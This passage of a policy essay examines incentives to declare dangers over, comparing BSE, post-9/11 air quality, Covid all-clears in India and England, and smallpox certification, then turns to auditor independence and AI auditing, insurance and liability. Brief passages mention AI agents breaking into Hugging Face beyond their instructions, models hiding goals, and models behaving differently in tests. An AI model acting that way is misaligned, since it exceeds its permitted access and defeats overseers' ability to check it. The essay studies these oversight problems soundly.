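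Any such agreement needs a way to catch cheats. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers two companies that agree to develop AI at a fraction *g* of full speed. If one secretly races and the other notices only after a time *L*, the cheat gains a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*). If the agreed speed is half of full speed, a company that cheats for six months gains a lead of three months of full-speed progress. An evaluator inside the company who noticed within two weeks would cut the lead to one week.

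In this model, no agreement lasts if the risk of disaster is too small compared with the profits from racing, however quickly the companies can detect cheating. A company that wants a joint slowdown therefore needs its rivals to believe that the danger is serious. The rivals know this, so they have a reason to doubt its warnings.

### Why rivals disbelieve each other's warnings

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, examines why two competing AI companies might distrust each other's warnings. Each company has a private system that may warn it of a coming danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A company that hears a warning from its rival can't rule out that the rival inflated the risk to slow it down.

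Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company thinks a danger is 20% likely, and that its rival would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. A warning from the rival should raise the company's estimate only to 27%. If the company could check the evidence, and this cut the false-warning rate from 60% to 5%, the same warning should raise its estimate to 82%.

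The paper describes a "hysteresis trap", in which both companies wait for too high a level of risk before acting, because they fear losing their position in the race. (Hysteresis means that a system's present state depends on its past, so it can stay stuck after conditions change.) For example, each company might be willing to start the safety project at a 10% risk if the other did the same, but wait for 40% if it had to act alone. If both see evidence of a 25% risk, neither acts, so even a convincing warning can fail to produce joint action.

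A company that tries to convince a rival of the danger by showing only its most alarming evidence can make things worse, because the rival will trust its next warning less. A warning is most credible when the rival could soon verify it independently. Making that possible may be hard, since the evidence could reveal how the company builds its models.

The model does not show that real companies are in this trap or measure how much they distrust one another. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 without waiting for its rivals, so at least some warnings lead a company to act alone. The model also describes what competing developers tell each other, and voters or investors may respond differently. A warning can be true even if a rival disbelieves it, and both companies in the trap can have good evidence of the danger.

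### Which claim pays, and when

The claim that benefits a speaker most depends on what the speaker needs at the time. The entries below are based only on incentives, and any of the claims could be true or sincere.

| Actor | Raising money | When a model nears release | Facing new rules | After an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | AI is extremely powerful and we can control it | This model is safe enough | AI is dangerous, if the rules would hurt rivals more; if not, it is under control | The fault was narrow and we have fixed it |
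| Start-up | The danger is exaggerated | Our model is too weak to be dangerous | The danger is exaggerated | Only the biggest models are dangerous |
| Safety organisation | The danger is serious and our work reduces it | The safeguards are unproven | The danger requires strict rules | Worse accidents will follow |
| Government agency | The danger continues and we can manage it | We need more time to check | The danger requires wider powers | The danger has grown, unless we approved the model |
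| Elected leader | AI will bring growth | The country needs this model to stay ahead | The danger is under control already | We have dealt with it |
| Dissenter | The danger is urgent | The company is rushing | Companies can't police themselves | I warned about this |

A leading developer has the most reason to vary its message by audience. It may tell legislators that AI could cause a catastrophe and tell customers that its latest model is safe. Both claims can be true, because a technology can be dangerous in general while one careful company's current product is not. Volvo sold cars for decades by reminding people of crashes and then offering them better protection. Hubinger likewise warned about extinction but said that the risk from present models is low.

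Saying that the danger continues can also justify going faster, if a company believes it is safer than its rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. In the model, a limited disaster has little effect on the race unless it also changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for instance by making them liable for damage. If each company thinks it is more likely than its rival to develop AI safely, the disaster speeds up the race, because each becomes more afraid of the rival winning.

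A developer confident that it is the safest should be willing to let the same outside evaluators test its safeguards and its rivals', and to publish the comparison.

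## What happened when interested parties declared other dangers over?

Governments have told people that beef was safe, that the air was safe and that an epidemic was nearly over, when they had a lot to gain from being believed. Some of these assurances went well beyond the evidence. But England lifted its Covid-19 restrictions in July 2021 amid similar suspicion and avoided the surge that many scientists expected. The World Health Organization (WHO) was also right when it declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The five cases can be compared by who spoke, what they gained, what evidence they had, who could contradict them, and what followed.

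### British beef

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. British vets identified it in late 1986. It became an epidemic because cattle feed contained the remains of other cattle. For the next decade, the government told the public that there was no evidence BSE could infect people and that beef was safe. In May 1990, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996, the government told Parliament that ten young people had a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal brain disease, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*. BSE had probably caused it.

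A scare over BSE would have hurt farmers and exports, and the Ministry of Agriculture was responsible for both farming and food safety. A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips spent 30 months investigating whether the ministry had lied to protect the industry. Its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) states that the government did not lie and that the ministry had no policy of favouring producers over consumers. Ministers and officials believed the risk to humans was remote and wanted to prevent an alarmist over-reaction, but the inquiry called their campaign of reassurance a mistake.

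The British government had some evidence for its belief that BSE was unlikely to harm people. Sheep have had a similar disease, scrapie, for centuries without any sign that it harms people. In 1989 an expert group under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged it most unlikely that BSE would affect human health, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. The case for safety weakened in 1990, when a pet cat died of a similar disease, which suggested that BSE could infect species that scrapie did not. The BSE Inquiry found that the government did not hide such discoveries. But the government never told the public that they had made human infection seem more likely.

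Beef was safe only if slaughterhouses properly removed the parts of cattle most likely to carry the infection, such as the brain and spinal cord, as the law had required since 1989. Some official reassurances left out this condition, so people took them to mean that BSE could not infect humans at all. The government also did not explain the possible risk to the people who had to carry out and enforce the rules, and enforcement was less rigorous because of the widespread belief that BSE was harmless to humans.

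A few outside scientists contradicted the government, but they had less data, and ministers could point to their own experts. The inquiry found that advisory committees had repeatedly watered down their assessments for fear of alarming the public, The Independent reported. In February 2001 the agriculture minister, Nick Brown, told the House of Commons that ministers had known since February 1988 that civil servants were worried about a link to human health (Hansard, 2001). He also blamed a "culture of deregulation" for making poor enforcement worse. Brown's Labour government had replaced the Conservative one responsible, so he had something to gain from this account, though he was relying on Phillips's findings.

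By February 2025, vCJD had killed 178 people in the UK, according to the National CJD Research and Surveillance Unit's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK (By Calendar Year)* (2025). Annual deaths peaked at 28 in 2000, and more than half of the deaths came after that year. The most recent was in 2016. Most of these people had probably eaten infected meat long before the government admitted the link, because the disease takes years to appear.

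vCJD killed far fewer people than it might have. In 2000, Azra Ghani and colleagues estimated in *Predicted vCJD mortality in Great Britain* that deaths could reach 136,000. There has been about one death for every 325,000 people in the country, so officials who thought the risk to any one person was small were right, but they could not have known this in 1990. Some doubt remains, because Noel Gill and colleagues studied stored appendixes in 2013 and suggested that about one person in 2,000 carries the abnormal protein associated with vCJD. Britain also still tests cattle for BSE, and found two cases among 98,862 animals in 2024, according to the *Annual report to Parliament on the monitoring programme for transmissible spongiform encephalopathies*.

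### The air in Manhattan

On 18 September 2001, a week after terrorists destroyed the World Trade Center, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Christine Todd Whitman, assured New Yorkers that their air was safe to breathe. The EPA did not have enough data to say so, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Response to the World Trade Center Collapse* (2003), an evaluation by the agency's internal watchdog. The collapse had covered Lower Manhattan in dust containing asbestos, lead, glass fibres and concrete, and the fires were still burning. For several pollutants, the EPA got its first results from outdoor air only after Whitman had spoken:

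| Pollutant | First results from outdoor air |
|---|---|
| Asbestos | 13 September |
| Benzene | 17 September |
| Mercury | 18 September |
| Cadmium, chromium and manganese | 20 September |
| Dioxin | 28 September |
| PCBs (toxic industrial chemicals) | 28 September |
| Fine and coarse particles | 4 October |

Even the asbestos results had gaps. By 17 September the EPA had collected 69 air samples for its most sensitive test, but it could not analyse 24 of them because dust had clogged the filters. More than a quarter of the settled dust samples contained over 1% asbestos. The EPA used 1% as its threshold only because that was the smallest amount one common test could measure, and nobody had shown that dust with less asbestos was safe.

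EPA officials later told the inspector general that Whitman's statement applied only to asbestos, outdoor air, long-term effects and healthy adults, and not to workers at the site. The agency's press releases generally mentioned only the exclusion of site workers. A parent with an asthmatic child and a dusty apartment would have had no reason to think the statement excluded them.

The White House Council on Environmental Quality reviewed the EPA's press releases and helped to remove warnings from them. The agency accepted every change the council suggested to one issued on 16 September, the day before the New York Stock Exchange reopened. The draft had expressed concern for clean-up workers and for office staff about to return to the area. The published version left this out and added a quotation from another official saying that it was safe to go back to work in the financial district. It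 also described dust samples containing 2.1% to 3.3% asbestos as "slightly above" the 1% threshold.

The EPA's chief of staff said the desire to reopen Wall Street and concerns about national security both influenced the early press releases about air quality after 9/11. The Associated Press' *White House influenced EPA post-9/11 air quality reports* describes how President Bush's senior environmental adviser also defended the White House's role on national security grounds. Keeping financial markets closed would have had real costs, and a government could reasonably have decided that people should return despite some uncertainty about the air. But people needed to know about that uncertainty to decide whether to wear a mask or keep their children away.

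The EPA's acting head replied that the inspector general had overemphasized press releases. She said that Whitman had been answering public fears about asbestos and that the agency had published its monitoring data online. The inspector general found no evidence that the EPA had tried to conceal results. Outside experts could therefore check the published measurements, but they had no data on pollutants that nobody had measured yet.

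Later evidence partly supported Whitman. An EPA draft evaluation concluded that outdoor air was unlikely to have harmed the general public after the first few days. There was too little data to judge the risk during those days. Independent experts mostly agreed that asbestos outside the disaster site had not greatly raised long-term risks. In an early medical study, 78% of rescue and recovery workers had lung problems, but Whitman's reassurance did not cover these workers. In 2009 Robert Brackbill and colleagues reported that about 10% of nearly 40,000 adults on a health register had been newly diagnosed with asthma since the attack. People caught in the original dust cloud were at greater risk. The register included many rescue workers and relied on people's own reports, so it does not show how much illness came from breathing the air after 18 September.

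### India's "endgame"

In January 2021, Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the World Economic Forum that India had saved humanity from a disaster by containing Covid-19. The following month, his party passed a resolution praising him for defeating the disease. On 7 March, the health minister, Harsh Vardhan, said India was in the "endgame" of the pandemic.

Reported infections had fallen from nearly 100,000 a day in September 2020 to about 11,000 in February. In October, a government-appointed committee of scientists had predicted this fall and thought the epidemic could be under control by the end of February if people kept taking precautions. There was reason for hope in February, but daily cases had risen again to about 18,000 by the time Vardhan spoke.

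The government's own national survey, which ended in January, found that only about one adult in five had antibodies from an earlier infection. The head of India's medical research council warned publicly that much of the population was still vulnerable. By 7 March, India had given about 21 million vaccine doses, for a population of almost 1.4 billion. Vardhan did urge people to get vaccinated, so he was not saying they could forget about the virus.

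India's government gained prestige from its apparent success against Covid-19, and several states were about to vote. Modi and his opponents held large election rallies, and millions of pilgrims gathered for the Kumbh Mela festival. In May, Reuters reported that scientists advising the government had warned officials in early March about a new, more contagious variant. It is unclear whether the warning reached Modi or Vardhan.

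Daily Covid-19 cases in India passed 400,000 in May 2021, and hospitals ran out of beds and oxygen. Prabhat Jha and colleagues estimated in *COVID mortality in India* (2022) that about 2.7 million people died of the disease between April and July 2021, several times the official figure. The Indian government has disputed such estimates.

The variant, later called Delta, would probably have caused a large wave whatever ministers said, as it did in many other countries. The all-clear may have made the wave worse by encouraging crowds and delaying preparations, but nobody can say how many deaths the all-clear caused. India appears not to have held a public inquiry like Phillips's, so it's hard to know what ministers privately believed.

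### England on 19 July 2021

Four months after Vardhan's speech, with Delta spreading fast in England too, Boris Johnson's government lifted almost all remaining restrictions. Nightclubs reopened, and the legal limits on gatherings and the requirement to wear masks ended. More than 100 scientists and doctors had signed a letter in *The Lancet* calling the plan a dangerous and unethical experiment. Critics accused Johnson of giving in to members of his own party who wanted "Freedom Day". He had plenty to gain, since businesses wanted to reopen and voters were tired of the rules.

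Johnson's government was more open about the risk than India's had been. Johnson said that the pandemic was far from over, and his new health secretary, Sajid Javid, warned that infections could reach 100,000 a day. Javid's warning went against the government's interest, because it invited people to oppose the policy. The government claimed only that vaccines had made the danger manageable.

It had good evidence for that. About two-thirds of British adults had received both vaccine doses, and English health officials estimated that two doses prevented more than 90% of hospital admissions from Delta. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, argued that further delay might only postpone deaths to the winter, when hospitals are busier. The government's scientific advisers published their minutes and projections, and the Office for National Statistics tested a random sample of households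 every week, so outsiders could quickly see if the policy was failing.

Modellers advising the government expected hospital admissions in England to peak at 1,000 to 2,000 a day, with 100 to 200 deaths. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told the BBC that 100,000 infections a day were almost inevitable. Instead, reported cases in the UK fell from about 47,000 a day to about 26,000 within two weeks. Admissions in England averaged fewer than 1,000 a day throughout the summer.

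The optimists were only partly right. The random survey showed a much smaller fall in England, from about one person in 65 infected to one in 75, and infections were higher again by October. Deaths across the UK averaged around 100 a day from August to October, close to the lower end of the projections. Nobody knows exactly why cases fell in July, and the government may have been lucky even if its decision was reasonable. Schools were closing for the summer, the European football championship had just ended, and many people remained cautious after the law changed.

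Johnson's alleged motives would have been the same if infections had doubled, so they were no guide to whether the vaccines would hold.

### How WHO certified the end of smallpox

WHO led the campaign against smallpox and had a strong interest in announcing victory. National governments also wanted credit, and some had hidden outbreaks. Somali officials, for example, concealed cases in Mogadishu in 1976. India celebrated its freedom from smallpox on Independence Day in August 1975, less than three months after its last patient fell ill. India was in fact free of the disease, but it was too early for anyone to be sure.

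Before certifying a country free of smallpox, WHO required at least two years of active searching without a known case. The length of the wait came from the biology of the disease. Smallpox could survive only by passing from person to person, because it had no animal host and nobody carried it for life. Each patient infected the next within about two or three weeks, so a chain of infection hidden for two years would need at least 35 cases in a row. Even if health workers missed 80% of cases, the chance that they would miss 35 in a row would be 0.8³⁵, or about one in 2,500.

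This calculation assumes that each case has a separate chance of being found. In a war zone that no health worker could enter, every case might go unnoticed. A long period without reported cases was therefore not enough, so search teams went into remote areas and showed people pictures of the disease. They checked children's faces for scars, since a pockmarked child born after a country's supposed last case would reveal a hidden outbreak. Laboratories tested samples from patients with similar rashes. In 1978 WHO offered $1,000 to the first person to report a genuine new case, which gave people outside the organization a reason to prove it wrong. It investigated more than a hundred rumours from around the world, and none led to a surviving chain of infection.

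International commissions then examined the evidence country by country. Their members came mostly from outside the country concerned. They read the records, visited to check them, and could ask for more work before certifying a country. One commission certified India free of smallpox in April 1977. A global commission reviewed all the findings and signed its conclusion in December 1979, a little over two years after the last natural case, in Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, declared smallpox eradicated on 8 May 1980.

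These commissions were close to being an independent certifier, meaning a body that judges whether a danger is over and neither gains from the answer nor is chosen by those who do. They fell short only in that WHO selected them. But sceptical governments would have kept vaccinating if they didn't believe the result, so WHO had good reason to choose people they would trust. The main history of the campaign, *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (1988), was also written by participants, including Frank Fenner, who chaired the global commission. The best evidence that they were right is that nobody has found a natural case in more than 45 years, which doesn't depend on their word.

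WHO's declaration that smallpox had been eradicated covered only natural smallpox. In 1978 the virus killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who almost certainly caught it from the smallpox laboratory below her workplace in Birmingham, England. Countries could stop routine vaccination, but WHO's commission recommended strict control of the remaining laboratory stocks, continued investigation of suspected cases and a reserve of vaccine for 200 million people.

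### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who spoke | What they gained | Main evidence | Who could contradict them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British beef | Ministers and officials | Calm, and a healthy beef trade | Scrapie had not harmed people | Outside scientists with less data | 178 deaths by 2025 |
| Manhattan air | The EPA, with White House editing | A quick return to work | Early asbestos tests | Outside experts, but only on pollutants already measured | Many sick rescue workers; less clear harm to the public |
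| India | Modi, his party and the health minister | Prestige before elections | Falling cases, until late February | Government scientists and independent ones | A wave that killed millions |
| England | Johnson's government | Relief for business and voters | High vaccination and tests of how well vaccines worked | Published advice and a weekly random survey | Cases fell at first; deaths continued |
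| Smallpox | WHO and its member states | Prestige, and an end to vaccination costs | Years of searching without a case | Anyone who found a case | No natural case since |

All five speakers had something to gain, so self-interest cannot explain why some were right and others wrong. The quality of their evidence explains the difference better. The English government knew how well its vaccines worked against the variant then spreading, and WHO had searched for the cases that would have disproved its claim. Vardhan spoke when most Indians had neither antibodies nor a vaccine, and Whitman spoke before many of the measurements had been taken.

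Caveats also tended to disappear as claims moved from experts to the public. People lost sight of Southwood's warning about being wrong and the Indian modellers' assumption that people would keep taking precautions, and the EPA never published most of the caveats that its officials later described. No one involved needed to invent a fact, because the claims were more reassuring without the caveats. Someone with a stake in the announcement has little reason to restore them.

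### Why false all-clears are easier to remember

Because of selection bias, these cases cannot show how often interested parties are wrong when they declare a danger over. They were chosen because they are well documented, and governments rarely spend 30 months investigating a reassurance that turned out to be true, such as a water company correctly telling customers they can stop boiling their water.

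If historians write about false all-clears more often than correct ones, their books can make all-clears look much less reliable than they are. Suppose governments give 1,000 all-clears and 900 are correct. If historians write about 80% of the false ones but only 5% of the correct ones, their books will cover 80 false all-clears and 45 correct ones. A reader would conclude that most all-clears are false, when only one in ten is.

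A fairer study would list all-clears before checking how they turned out. Researchers could take every government that lifted its Covid-19 restrictions in 2021, record what evidence it had and what it stood to gain, and only then look at what happened. They would still have to decide when to stop looking, because England's reopening looked much better in early August than in late October.

Knowing the outcome also distorts how people judge the decision. Vardhan's speech might now look like ordinary political boasting if Delta had appeared six months later, and Johnson might be the standard example of a reckless leader if the variant had been slightly better at evading vaccines.

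The five cases can still disprove some general claims. The BSE Inquiry's findings show that people can give a mistaken all-clear without lying, and smallpox eradication shows that an organisation with an interest in success can prove to sceptics that it has succeeded. But the cases differ in too many ways to show which feature determined the outcome. For example, independent commissions checked that smallpox was gone, but smallpox cases were also unusually easy to find.

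### Lying, overconfidence and hidden doubts

A dishonest speaker makes a claim they don't believe, while an overconfident one believes a claim more strongly than the evidence justifies. Someone who withholds uncertainty may believe the claim, and may even be right, but leaves out doubts that listeners need. The same person can do more than one of these.

Dishonesty is the hardest thing for an inquiry to prove, because the inquiry has to establish what someone privately thought. Phillips's team had access to government papers and witnesses, and found that officials sincerely believed what they said. Many recognised in theory that BSE might infect people but felt "in their heart of hearts" that it never would. NASA's managers may have felt much the same about the shuttle before Challenger. In the Manhattan case, nobody has shown that the people who edited the press releases thought the air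 was dangerous. The White House council declined to meet the inspector general's staff, so its reasons are less clear than the British officials'.

Withheld uncertainty is easier to prove than a lie, because drafts and emails survive. The inspector general could compare two versions of a press release and see which warnings had been removed. Withholding uncertainty can also do as much harm as lying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials are 95% sure a food is harmless but see a 5% chance that it will kill one in 10,000 of the 50 million people who eat it. If they say it is safe, they will most likely be right, but the expected toll is 250 deaths, and people who might have avoided the food are never told about the risk.

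Comparing a claim with what the speaker could have known at the time shows whether it was overconfident. Vardhan was overconfident by that standard, whatever he privately thought, because the antibody survey had been public for a month. Ferguson was overconfident in the opposite direction when he called 100,000 daily infections almost inevitable, and he had nothing obvious to gain by saying so.

### How AI differs

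Smallpox was over once nobody had it, and laboratories could confirm whether a sick person did. AI has no agreed equivalent of a case. People disagree about whether the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed a dangerous loss of control or were just following their instructions when they entered a system they shouldn't have. The number of cases would never reach zero if it included every disobeyed instruction, but it might stay at zero until it was too late if it included only catastrophes.

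WHO could calculate a sensible waiting period because it knew how quickly smallpox spread from person to person, but nobody knows how long a serious flaw in an AI system could remain hidden. BSE may be the closer comparison, since years passed between people eating infected meat and the first deaths.

The danger from AI also changes with each new model. The smallpox virus stayed similar enough for the same vaccine to work everywhere, but India's hopeful COVID-19 figures came largely from before the Delta variant spread. AI developers deliberately build more capable systems every few months, so an all-clear for one year's models may not apply to the next year's.

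A mistaken announcement that AI danger has passed may also be impossible to correct. Britain removed more cattle from the food supply after 1996, and England brought back some restrictions in December 2021 when the Omicron variant arrived. These corrections came too late for many people, but a working government still existed to make them, which might not be the case after the worst AI catastrophe.

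AI researchers have one advantage over the officials in these cases, because they can look for some kinds of failure without waiting for victims. A developer can copy a model and put it through millions of simulated emergencies before release, whereas no scientist could ethically have fed thousands of people BSE-infected beef to see who fell ill. The tests are only reliable if the model behaves in the simulation as it would outside it.

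## What can weaken the incentive to declare too early?

An outside auditor can correct a company's bias only if the auditor doesn't share it. Most auditors are paid by the companies they judge, which gives them a reason to be lenient. An experiment in India suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make them far more honest.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the state's pollution board. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480)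 for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them in the new system for two years. It had four parts:

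- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

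Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited factories in the old system, whose auditors did not know anyone would check.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system removed about 80% of the false reports. Under the old system, auditors had mostly invented figures that would attract no attention. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell just below the legal limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings at the same factories.

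Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once. Under the new system, these firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms.

These results let us estimate how strong the evidence from an interested party's word is, using real numbers instead of the invented ones used earlier. Suppose auditors always passed readings that were truly within the limit. Then auditors in the old system also passed about 65% of the readings over the limit, so a pass was only 1.5 times as likely for a reading within the limit as for one over it. In the new system they passed about 14% of the readings over the limit, which made a pass about 7 times as likely for a reading within it. Someone who began 50% sure that a reading was within the limit should have been 61% sure after a pass in the old system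 and 88% sure after a pass in the new one.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations once the board was receiving honest reports, mostly in water and at the dirtiest factories. A few extreme readings account for part of this drop, and limiting their influence cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The board saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for the worst offenders, so factories slightly over the limit had little reason to improve.

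The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but Duflo and colleagues did not randomize its timing. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### Credit ratings

A company that borrows by selling bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie studied the early 1970s, when Moody's already charged bond issuers but Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After it began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

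Duflo and colleagues cite two later studies with similar findings. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex investments built from other debts. The staff who monitored existing ratings were more accurate than the staff who dealt with new business, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades.

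This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, because agencies and the bonds they rate can differ in ways unrelated to payment. Charging investors has problems too. An investor who already owns a bond would rather not see its rating fall, and people who haven't paid can often find out the rating.

The finding about business at stake is worrying for AI auditing. A Gujarati auditor who lost one factory could look for another among hundreds, but an auditor of frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen possible clients and could lose a large part of its income if one left.

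### Who chooses the AI auditor?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories committed to four layers of control, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document contains no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and does not name the auditors. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it does not set a common testing method.

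On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, CNA reported. An auditor could therefore start work a month before those standards exist. The companies will write the standards themselves and each will hire its own auditor, and on both points this resembles Gujarat's old system more than its new one.

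A federal task force could put some pressure on companies. Its leaders warned them in October that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents, and one of the leaders is building a system for companies to report breaches and hacks. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

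Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company. Dario Amodei promised them for Anthropic in September, and Sam Altman promised them for OpenAI. They can see more than an auditor who visits for a week, and can notice a problem before the company has prepared an explanation. They may also come to share the views of the people they work beside. Because the promises are voluntary, each company can choose its evaluators and decide what they see, and neither promise is known to include the power to stop a release.

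Outsiders invited by a developer can find weaknesses, as METR and Redwood Research did when they reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, though they did not verify the repairs. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it accepts free access to their models. Taking no payment removes the auditor's usual financial conflict, but METR still depends on the developers for access.

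| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who grants access | What happens to the findings | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's new system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | The factory, under a legal duty | The board receives them | The board can close the factory |
| White House accord | The company | The company | The company | The company's board receives them | The company |
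| Embedded evaluators | The company | Depends on the contract | The company | Depends on the contract | The company |
| METR and Redwood review | OpenAI, by agreeing to the review | METR's past policy is to take no fee | OpenAI | The evaluators published them | OpenAI |

Two American states have gone beyond voluntary promises. Illinois has an audit law, so a developer there can't choose to go without an audit. But Gujarat's audits were compulsory too. A company that is legally required to hire an auditor normally still chooses the auditor, pays the fee and provides the access, as with ordinary company accounts. Unless a law changes those arrangements, it mainly adds a penalty for refusing. Publication and the power to stop a release need separate rules, because otherwise an auditor who finds a serious fault may have nobody to tell except the client.

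A 2025 California bill, AB 1405, would create a registry of auditors, run by a state agency that publishes information about them and accepts complaints of misconduct. This could keep out obvious frauds. But a registry doesn't select auditors, pay them or give them access, and it has no power over releases. Gujarat could already strike off dishonest auditors, but most auditors still filed false reports because nobody repeated their measurements.

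### Could Gujarat's system work for AI?

A government could copy the Gujarat system by collecting a fee from every frontier developer, assigning auditors at random and paying a second team to repeat one test in five. The fee would hardly matter to companies that take in billions of dollars a month. Finding auditors would be harder than funding them, because few people outside the companies have the skills. Random assignment also achieves little if there are only three auditing firms.

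A second engineer can check a measurement of particles in smoke. A second team can also check some AI test results, such as how often a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon. It is much harder to check a judgement about whether a model is hiding its goals. Two honest teams could disagree, and paying them to agree might only teach each to guess the other's answer.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which the person in charge secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. For AI, this would mean planting a flaw in a model. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did something like this in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's inner workings and training data, while the team that failed could only talk to it. Planted flaws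 could therefore test whether a company has given its auditors enough access, as well as the auditors' skill.

Honest reports also help only if someone acts on them. Gujarat's factories cut their pollution because the pollution board could shut them down. Under the accord, the auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's own board. The committee may respond well, but the accord gives it no legal duty to delay anything.

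### Criteria fixed before the result

A company can make its all-clear more believable by announcing in advance what would count as success. There is some evidence from medicine that this works. Since 2000, researchers running large American trials have had to register them publicly and state beforehand which outcome they would use to judge the treatment. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at major US government-funded trials of treatments for heart disease. They found that 17 of 30 showed a benefit before 2000, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things also changed, including the treatments being tested, but the fall is what one would expect if researchers could no longer pick whichever result looked best.

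Fixed criteria are weaker when whoever wrote them can change them, as may be the case with Anthropic's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about the policy containing that pledge, quotes a critic who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Odysseus passing the Sirens. But from the beginning, the policy had a clause that let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. In October 2024 the company replaced some numerical thresholds with less precise ones, and SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

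Banning developers from changing their criteria would go too far, because nobody can choose AI thresholds as confidently as WHO chose its two-year wait for smallpox. A developer could promise that new criteria will apply only to its next model, and publish the current model's results under both the old and new criteria. It would then gain nothing by loosening a threshold after seeing a bad result. The promise would be stronger if an outsider had to approve any change, because the company could otherwise change the promise too.

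### Liability and insurance

Making a company pay for the harm it causes gives it a reason to be careful even if no regulator is watching. Insurance can strengthen this incentive. An insurer that sells $1 billion of cover for $5 million a year will lose money on average if the annual chance of a full claim is above 0.5%, so it has a reason to inspect the client and charge more for weak safeguards. Others can also use the insurer's price to judge the risk, because the insurer loses money if it is too optimistic.

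The signal disappears if insurers refuse to sell the cover. In October 2025 The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, insurers are now adding broad AI exclusions to their ordinary policies, although they have also begun to sell special AI cover.

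Even a rich company could owe more in damages than it can pay. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year. A disaster that did $1 trillion of damage would cost more than seven times what it held. The company's shares were worth more than $1 trillion when it listed, but their value depends on future profits that few people would expect after such a disaster. This is the judgment-proof problem, and insurers share it because they can't pay out more than they own either.

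Governments sometimes respond by limiting what an industry has to pay. The United States has done this for nuclear power since 1957, when insurers would not cover a major accident. Together, operators now pay for roughly the first $16 billion of damage. The limit made it possible to build reactors, but it also means operators don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents.

### How securities law treats a misleading reassurance

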